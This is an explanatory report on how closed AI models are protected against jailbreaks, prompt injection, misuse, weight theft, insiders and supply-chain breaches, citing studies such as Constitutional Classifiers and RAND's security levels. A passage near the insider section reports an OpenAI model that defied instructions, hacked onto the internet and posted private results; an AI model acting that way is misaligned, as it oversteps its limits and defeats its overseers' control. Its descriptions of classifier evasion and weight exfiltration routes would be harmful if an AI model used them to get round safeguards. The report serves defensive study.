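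The defences hid the direction of the weakness without removing it. A staircase is similar: it is flat almost everywhere, so someone who looks only at the slope under his feet can't tell which way is up, but the stairs still lead to the next floor. The three researchers designed attacks that allowed for this, in some cases by treating the stairs as a ramp, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

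A defence needs adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Nasr and colleagues think that researchers on language models forgot this lesson. Many defences had been tested only against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic search program not adapted to them. The group retested 12 defences, assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, an assumption they trace to Kerckhoffs. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

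Two of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. One marks the trusted text and the other repeats the user's request. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks got through, but an adaptive search raised the success rate above 95% for both defences. In a competition, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

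*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues got past all eight prompt-injection defences they tested in 2025, with success rates above 50%. The paper adds that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed test is usually not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

The automated attacker that extracted secrets from the three commercial models also made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is a strong result for a narrow task, because the developers of a password filter know what it has to block. Writing a filter that catches every possible explanation of how to make a weapon would be much harder. Fairoze and colleagues showed that even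 a password can leak through its effect on other answers.

These experiments mostly show whether a defence can fail, not how much work an attacker needs to make it fail. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't measuring difficulty. Because a secret design might make attacks harder, the time attackers need is the more relevant measure here.

The UK AI Security Institute has published how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. The tests covered each system's defences against biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. That is about 40 times as long, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Still, it had found a universal jailbreak in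 every system it had tested, and defences outside biology were often much weaker.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The best-documented safeguard on a closed model is Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company built the first version:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the system should allow and block. It might allow an explanation of school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
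2. A model without refusal training writes many example requests and answers for each category.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples and disguises some of them as known jailbreaks.
4. The developer trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results.

The first trial was a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. One apparent success exploited a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier had flagged a problem. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

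Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version of its classifier system cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration of the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four people or teams did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

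The 3,700 hours of work is the combined time of everyone who took part, including people with little skill, so it doesn't show how long a universal jailbreak takes. An expert might need a single day. Conditions in the challenge also helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers after an attack.

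In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on later versions. They found that attackers could evade the original pair by scattering a request through harmless material or having the model answer in disguised language. Reading each answer together with its request makes these tricks easier to spot. The table compares four versions. A serious weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

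| Version | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

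The fall in cost is impressive, but the improvement in security is less certain because so few weaknesses were found. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions and rewards also changed between versions.

The results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report that about 1,700 hours of testing on the final version produced no universal jailbreak.

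Even a successful jailbreak may make a model's answers worse. Cunningham's group tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of the disguises that had fooled the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Someone trying to build a weapon who can't check the answers would have trouble using a model that is wrong more than half the time. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

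### A safeguard that uses the hidden weights

The probe in the final version is an unusual case of closure directly helping the defender. As the model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers. The probe is a logistic regression, the type of small model that Tramèr's group copied. From the numbers at each token, $\psi_t$, its own learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it calculates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

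$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot \psi_t + b)}}$$

The model has already calculated $\psi_t$, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham's group estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on an open Google model with 27 billion weights, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe can therefore run on all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of that traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

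The developer can thus use white-box access to defend the model, while the attacker sees only text. Someone running an open-weight model could build the same probe, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model would leave the probe out.

### Do the classifiers still work once people know how?

Anthropic has published much about this defence, including the training method, examples from the constitution and the proportions in which the final version combines its two scores. The public challenge opened on the day the company announced the original paper, so participants could read how the classifiers worked before attacking them. That made the challenge a reasonable test of Kerckhoffs's principle, and the system did fairly well.

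The test was incomplete because Sharma and colleagues say they "omit certain details to preserve system security", and attackers never had the classifiers' weights to practise on. However, a trained classifier is more like a key than the main model is, because the developer can replace it much more cheaply, which makes a stolen copy of the old one worth less. An attacker who knows the general design must still find an input that gets past the particular classifier in use.

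In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack needs no access to the design or the weights and uses only whether the system blocks each input, so it would have worked even if the design had not been published.

An attacker whose search learns from blocked requests has to submit many of them, however, and the developer can count them. If the search needs 100,000 blocked requests and the developer bans each account after five, the attacker needs 20,000 accounts. That would stop most individuals but not a large organisation, since Anthropic attributed about 24,000 accounts to the distillation campaigns it exposed in February.

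Honest customers would rarely reach the limit. If refusals were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 requests would have about a one in 6,000 chance of five or more refusals. In practice they are not independent, since a toxicologist will trigger the classifier far more often than a lawyer, so a person would have to review the account before banning it.

### Fine-tuning gives some of the control back

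When a customer gives a fine-tuning service a set of examples $D$, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the model reproduces the examples better:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, D)$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the model reproduces the examples, $\nabla_\theta L$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The customer can't read $\theta$ or the gradient, but he chooses $D$, which determines the direction in which the weights move. This control is part of what white-box access provides, and it is enough to weaken the model's refusals, which also come from training.

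Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's service on a handful of harmful examples, at a cost of less than a dollar (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless examples weakened the refusals too, though less.

A fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can screen the training examples, test the result and keep its classifiers running. Screening is the weakest of these measures, because examples that each look harmless may together weaken the model's refusals. The UK AI Security Institute warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate. A developer that relies heavily on refusal training is more exposed to this risk than one whose main safeguards run outside the model.

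### What monitoring catches

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure is a poor measure of serious misuse because it covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company offers no service. For a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and used the findings to update its classifiers.

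The five biological cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are more revealing. They involved working scientists whose work, the company says, could support the development of biological weapons, but it doesn't claim that they intended harm.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to alter a virus. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. The platform used a service that kept no records of the requests, which made them harder to monitor. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days and changed the platform to send biology requests to models with looser safeguards.

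In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of the exchanges were with two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models provided mostly clerical help. The safeguards didn't keep the user out, but they reduced the danger by limiting the researcher to weaker models.

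The users in the other three cases got further. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker, although the same knowledge could help someone make one stronger. The classifiers' purpose is to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm, so by design they left two other projects, on venoms and toxins, largely unblocked. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, not for the biology. Its monitoring might have missed a researcher who did the same work from a permitted country.

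Nobody knows how many such users the company missed. Five detections would mean about ten serious cases in total if monitoring catches half of them, or about 100 if it catches one in 20. More bans could mean better detection or more misuse. Anthropic also needed a special search to find about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science.

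A ban also cannot undo help the user has already received. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and had divided the work among many sessions to hide its purpose. By then, the group had built simulation tools that it could run without Claude. Even so, the developer of an open-weight model would probably never have learned that the group existed.

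Better records should help with some of these gaps. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic now requires requests to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. When its safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, Anthropic also sends that request to a less capable model. Users who know about these measures still can't switch them off, though they can go to another provider.

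### Checking the user instead of the request

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that no classifier can allow all the benefits of such research and prevent all the harm, because the same request may serve either purpose. It argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI restricted access to certain cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. When a developer withholds the whole model, outsiders have nothing to jailbreak. But if the public and restricted versions share the same weights, the public version may still have the restricted ability, and a successful jailbreak could give users access to it.

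Vetting reduces the number of potential attackers and gives each of them more to lose. An anonymous user who loses an account can open another, but a named employee of a security company risks his job and perhaps his employer's access. Investigators also have far fewer accounts to watch. If a service with ten million users flags one in 1,000 for review, its staff have 10,000 cases to examine. At the same rate, a programme with 2,000 members would produce two.

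Deciding whom to trust is harder. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution and might have passed a simple check of identity and employment. In the grant case, Anthropic was worried partly because a military institute would host the work. Good vetting must therefore consider the institution and the project as well as the person. Resellers who recruit real people to pass identity checks could also try to rent approved users' accounts.

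There is little evidence so far on how well vetting works. Only one case of the misuse that Anthropic describes between December 2025 and August 2026, a case of illicit distillation, involved Mythos-class models or Fable. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic's account covers only misuse that it detected, and someone reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos.

Vetting loses much of its value once another developer offers the same ability without checks, which the open-weight lag suggests may take only months.

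## How well are the weights guarded against thieves and insiders?

A thief who copies a closed model's weights escapes the classifiers, bans and vetting, and avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

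### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection
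- attacks specific to AI, including distillation and extraction through the API
- reaching isolated networks, or eavesdropping on them
- physical entry, from a planted USB device to an armed break-in
- attacks through suppliers
- bribing or blackmailing employees, or placing a spy among the job applicants

Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch had been available for more than two years.

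RAND ranks attackers in five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption, access control, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, outside testing |
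| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights in ordinary work, approval by several people, background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

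SL3 also calls for two independent layers of defence, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If every layer has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, an attacker gets through two layers 1% of the time and through four layers 0.01% of the time. But if one administrator controls several layers, an attacker can get through all of them by bribing that person.

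The levels are expert judgements, and the higher ones are less certain. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

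### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer can start by keeping the weights in fewer places. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may copy them to other servers and that the company may not know of every copy. But the same security rules apply to all copies, so the company must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed locations, and researchers can't make another copy for convenience.

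RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights at SL3. At most 20 people could make copies, 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on them in a sealed environment with limited output. Everyone else would use the model through software that never hands over the weights. That software needs careful design, because even a function that returns only one weight per call could let an engineer extract the model by calling it a trillion times. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings don't meet RAND's standard, since they give the user full access to the weights.

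Some of the experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Requiring a second person's approval protects the weights against a rogue employee and against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's authorisation. The permission then expires automatically. But an attacker who controls two accounts could approve his own request. RAND's SL4 therefore adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that guards the weights, so that an attacker can't propose and approve a change overnight.

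Some of these defences rely on secrecy. RAND recommends honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has reason to open and that sets off an alarm if anyone does. Most employees shouldn't know where the honeypots are. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that it planned to use fake weights. The method can still work after being announced, because a thief who knows that some copies are fake still has to work out which. However, according to RAND, many experts consider honeypots ineffective.

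### Decrypting the weights only while in use

Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before calculating with them. An intruder who controls the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with a sealed area inside the hardware, called a trusted execution environment.

In the version RAND recommends, the sealed area generates the encryption key and never releases it, so no person ever sees it. The area runs only code that the developer has inspected and signed. That code decrypts the weights, calculates the answer and sends out only the answer, so even an administrator with full control of the machine can't read the weights. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, because the developer could publish the whole design and a thief would still need the key.

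RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was important, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for large commercial models, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* soon after the company released GPT-4.5 in 2025. He also found that the available features did not scale to full-size models and needed much more testing. The hardware may have improved since these assessments. Even a perfect sealed area would not protect the weights if the signed code contained a mistake that let them out.

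### Slowing the exit

A model's size gives its owner an advantage that the owner of a password doesn't have, because a very large file takes time to move. If a model has $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bytes each, and data can leave at $r$ bits per second, copying the weights takes

$$t = \frac{8Nb}{r}$$

A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief needs about 2.2 hours to copy the weights at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives the company much longer to notice.

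RAND goes much further. At SL3, it suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights per year for people who run their own code on them, and gives the example of a server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, hardware such as low-capacity cables would limit all outgoing traffic to roughly 5% of the weights per year.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work reasonably well when each parameter is stored in only four bits, which would halve the one-terabyte file. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size.

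| Limit on outgoing data | Full terabyte | Four-bit copy | One-tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the terabyte per year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

Even a two-year delay would make most thefts for commercial purposes pointless, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months. The delay would matter less to a thief who wanted a dangerous ability that no open model had.

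The developer also has to limit everyone's combined output, in addition to setting individual quotas. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive a gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte of weights, but 50 together would need only 20 months. They could take 60% of the weights in a year, far above RAND's example of a 1% total limit.

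Ordinary answers create a bigger problem, because a popular service sends out far more data than such a limit allows. If a token takes up about four bytes, a limit of 5% of a terabyte per year allows about 400 tokens per second, enough for eight customers receiving 50 per second each. The developer could spread customers over many separate installations with a limit on each, but a thief who broke into 20 of them could take a different 5% from each and have the complete file within a year.

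A thief who controls the server could therefore disguise the weights as answers and send them to his own customer accounts. At 100 tokens per second, one account would need 79 years to receive a terabyte, while 1,000 accounts would need about 29 days. A large organisation could obtain that many accounts, as the distillation campaigns showed. Raw weights would look like gibberish, which could set off the alarms that RAND's SL3 includes for large amounts of unreadable output. The thief could hide the data in normal-looking sentences, but each sentence would carry much less of it.

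RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits seem most promising for research systems, where few people need large outputs. They protect small models poorly. A model with 27 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which would take 30 hours to copy out at one megabit per second.

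### What Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic began limiting outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It called the limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would have great difficulty removing the weights before somebody noticed. The standard included more than 100 new controls, among them two-person approval and a system that lets only approved programs run on employees' computers. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range the company had planned.

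The security part of the standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, nor roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. That may be right for weapons, but a state could also want the weights for their commercial value.

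Anthropic's security standard covers fewer insiders than it seems to. It previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, but on 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who had never hacked anything but could apply for an hour's access would count as sophisticated, while an expert hacker in the marketing department would count as a basic insider. The standard therefore covers only insiders who have no such access and can't request it.

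Anthropic's two-person rule applies mainly to this second group, and the company said at the launch that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The rule makes theft harder, but Anthropic does not claim that it stops these insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand disgruntled employees without any such exception, so ASL-3 falls short of it despite the matching number.

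On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular risk reports. The existing protections stayed in place. Anthropic said that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards since their launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix on the old levels. According to Blockchain News, the new goals include ambitious research projects on information security and complete records of critical development work, which AI would search for signs of insider threats. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched its planned projects, which is a much easier goal to meet than stopping a particular kind of thief.

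Other companies have used RAND's scale to set targets. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. But RAND offers its levels as guidance, not as a standard with inspections, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company meets its target. Brundage wrote that some leading companies admitted they could not yet stop sophisticated state attackers, and that others were not trying to. In July 2026 Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* still called AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly". That is a journalist's assessment, not a test result, but it is consistent with the limits the companies themselves have stated.

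### What insiders have taken

The known cases at AI companies mostly involve methods and documents. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Prosecutors said he had pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. At the time, he was involved with two technology companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

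In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok chatbot before taking a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there, without ruling on whether the accusation was true.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data.

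A limit of one megabit per second would have made no difference in cases like these. A 50-page document with 150 kilobytes of text would pass through it in just over a second, and an engineer can leave with the main idea in his head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to such secrets and identifies 44 ways for methods to leak, many of them through people. The experts consulted for the paper rated these routes as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Careless employees can give away as much as spies do, for example in a conference talk.

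Stolen weights give a thief one finished model at once. A stolen method helps him only if he has the chips, data and staff to use it, but he can apply it to every model he trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who gained eight months of such progress could train an equally good model with half the computing power. His advantage would shrink as rivals found new methods, or as his own researchers reached the point where they would have discovered the stolen ones anyway.

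Transformer points out that a malicious employee could take over an otherwise well-behaved internal model and have it send its own weights to a foreign government. A model could also act against instructions. One unreleased OpenAI model, told to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. Companies should therefore test their controls against models as well as people, although the incident doesn't show that the model could have copied out its own weights, which are far larger than benchmark results. A limit on outgoing data works the same way against both.

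### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

As far as is publicly known, nobody has stolen the weights of a leading closed model from its developer's own servers. But weights have leaked after developers shared copies with outsiders. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

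These leaks became known because somebody published the files. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the original files would still be in place. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that the public would have heard about such a theft only 10% of the time. Hearing nothing then lowers the 30% only to 28%. If the thief wanted to sell or publish the model, the chance of hearing about it might be 90%, and hearing nothing would lower the same 30% to 4%. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal has put a leading model on the open market, but very weak evidence that no intelligence agency has stolen one.

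Developers may also know more than they disclose. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum stayed out of the news for more than a year, and Transformer found that at least ten weeks passed before the company disclosed the GitHub incident. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but lets them file these reports privately. The state's threshold for reporting an incident is so high that one policy specialist doubted whether the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face met it.

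### Can security improve without slowing research?

Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think that companies can't protect AI systems from capable states, or can do so only by ruining their research. He accepts much of their case. An attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work, the US and Israel sabotaged a heavily guarded nuclear plant in Iran, and employees resent even routine precautions. A company that slowed its research by half for security would fall behind its rivals.

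He is more hopeful about the weights because they are enormous and almost nobody needs to read them directly. Most researchers only need to run a model or adjust it, which they can do through a controlled interface. He also points to the private keys behind secure websites. Billions of people rely on these keys, which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

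The comparison with keys is encouraging but only partly fits. A signing key can stay inside a small device that performs a few simple operations, while a large model runs on many chips and sends out answers all day. Still, Brundage's argument doesn't require perfect security, because a developer would gain a great deal just by making theft more expensive than training a similar model. He thinks governments and companies could lower the cost of security by jointly funding confidential computing and secure interfaces that anyone could use.

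He doubts that it is practical for companies to protect most of their methods, which an engineer can pass on in a sentence or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can at least reduce the losses, mainly through compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the information needed for their work. At the lower levels this adds little to normal business practice. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting (long familiar in nuclear power) and restrictions on travel and remote work.

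Compartments slow research because they keep people from sharing ideas. A group of 100 researchers contains 4,950 pairs who could compare notes, but splitting it into five sealed teams of 20 leaves only 950, about a fifth. Someone who leaves for a rival takes only one team's secrets, but the lost conversations include some that would have caught mistakes.

Secrecy also makes it harder for employees to criticise the company. After the intrusion at OpenAI, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying that he had leaked information and denying that his security concerns were the cause. He called the dismissal politically motivated. Whoever is right, a company with strict rules about leaks can use them to justify dismissing a critic, which gives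 other employees a reason to keep quiet.

A separate reporting channel can reduce this risk. Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy in February 2026, and added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. But employees can only report what they can see, and someone without access to a model's test results won't know that a colleague has misread them. Guarding only the weights avoids much of this problem, because a company can deny nearly all its staff access to the weights and still show them the model's safety test results.

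## How do suppliers, partners and connected systems expose what is hidden?

A developer's two-person rules and limits on outgoing data protect only the systems it controls. To build and sell a closed model, the developer also has to work with cloud companies, contractors, testers and customers. A few of them hold the weights, and many more have a way to use the model or know something about its design.

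| Who touches the model | What they hold | What a leak there exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud providers | The machines that store and run the model | Weights and customers' requests |
| Partners who receive a copy | The complete file | Weights |
| Data-labelling contractors | Training examples and grading instructions | Design facts |
| Evaluators | Early access, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Use of the model |
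| Makers of software packages | Code that runs inside other companies' systems | Credentials, and whatever those unlock |
| Resellers | Accounts that they share among their customers | Use of the model, by people the developer can't identify |
| Enterprise customers | API keys | Use of the model, at the customer's expense |
| Tool-using agents | Passwords for the systems they work in | Credentials and the customer's data |
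| Owners of phones and private servers | A disguised or encrypted copy | Weights, if the disguise fails |

A cloud provider is in the strongest position to expose a developer's secrets because it owns the machines. Its technicians also have physical access to those machines, which confidential computing on AI chips could not yet guard against in 2024. A flaw in the sealed area of a chip maker's hardware would affect every developer that relies on it. Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a leading model by either route. There are few such suppliers, and each would lose a great deal of business if a customer's weights leaked, so developers can bargain for strict terms and inspections, but they have much less control over subcontractors.

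### Copies that partners leaked

The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model both started with outsiders who had legitimately received a copy. The companies knew from vetting who the recipients were, but they had no control over the files after sharing them.

Neither company could undo the loss. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a scan for AI servers that their owners had left open to the internet. One was a desktop program on a stranger's computer, with 35 models in its library. More than two years after the leak from Mistral's customer, the library still included miqu-70b, the leaked prototype that Mistral never officially released.

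A developer that wants a partner's feedback on an unreleased model can usually host the model and give the partner an account instead of a copy of the weights. If the partner lets somebody else in, the developer can close the account.

### From a poisoned package to a restricted model

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. They used data that another group had stolen from a contractor, in a theft that began with a piece of free software.

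The software was LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. To do this it needs the user's API keys for all of those companies, which makes it a good place to steal keys. According to a timeline from the security company Datadog, reported by TechInformed, the attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for known flaws, on 19 March, then LiteLLM on 24 March and a package called Telnyx on 27 March. In this kind of attack, the attackers publish a malicious version under the package's usual name. Companies install it as a routine update, and it runs with whatever access the genuine package had.

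One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A data contractor can know a lot about a closed model without holding any part of it. For example, if a developer asks doctors to grade a model's answers against a list of 30 criteria, the list reveals which skills the developer is working on and what it counts as a good answer. A distiller would otherwise have to infer this from thousands of the model's answers.

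It is unclear how much data Mercor lost. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have its data and published samples, and Tom's Hardware puts the alleged theft at about four terabytes. Mercor confirmed the incident but declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data. The stolen material may have included methods for training leading models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. These customers took the risk seriously, but a careful company would do so even before knowing what was taken.

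A few weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access so that they could strengthen their own security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into the model on the day of the announcement. One of them used their access as an outside contractor for Anthropic. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices from the Mercor data. According to Tom's Hardware, its members built simple websites with Mythos to avoid notice.

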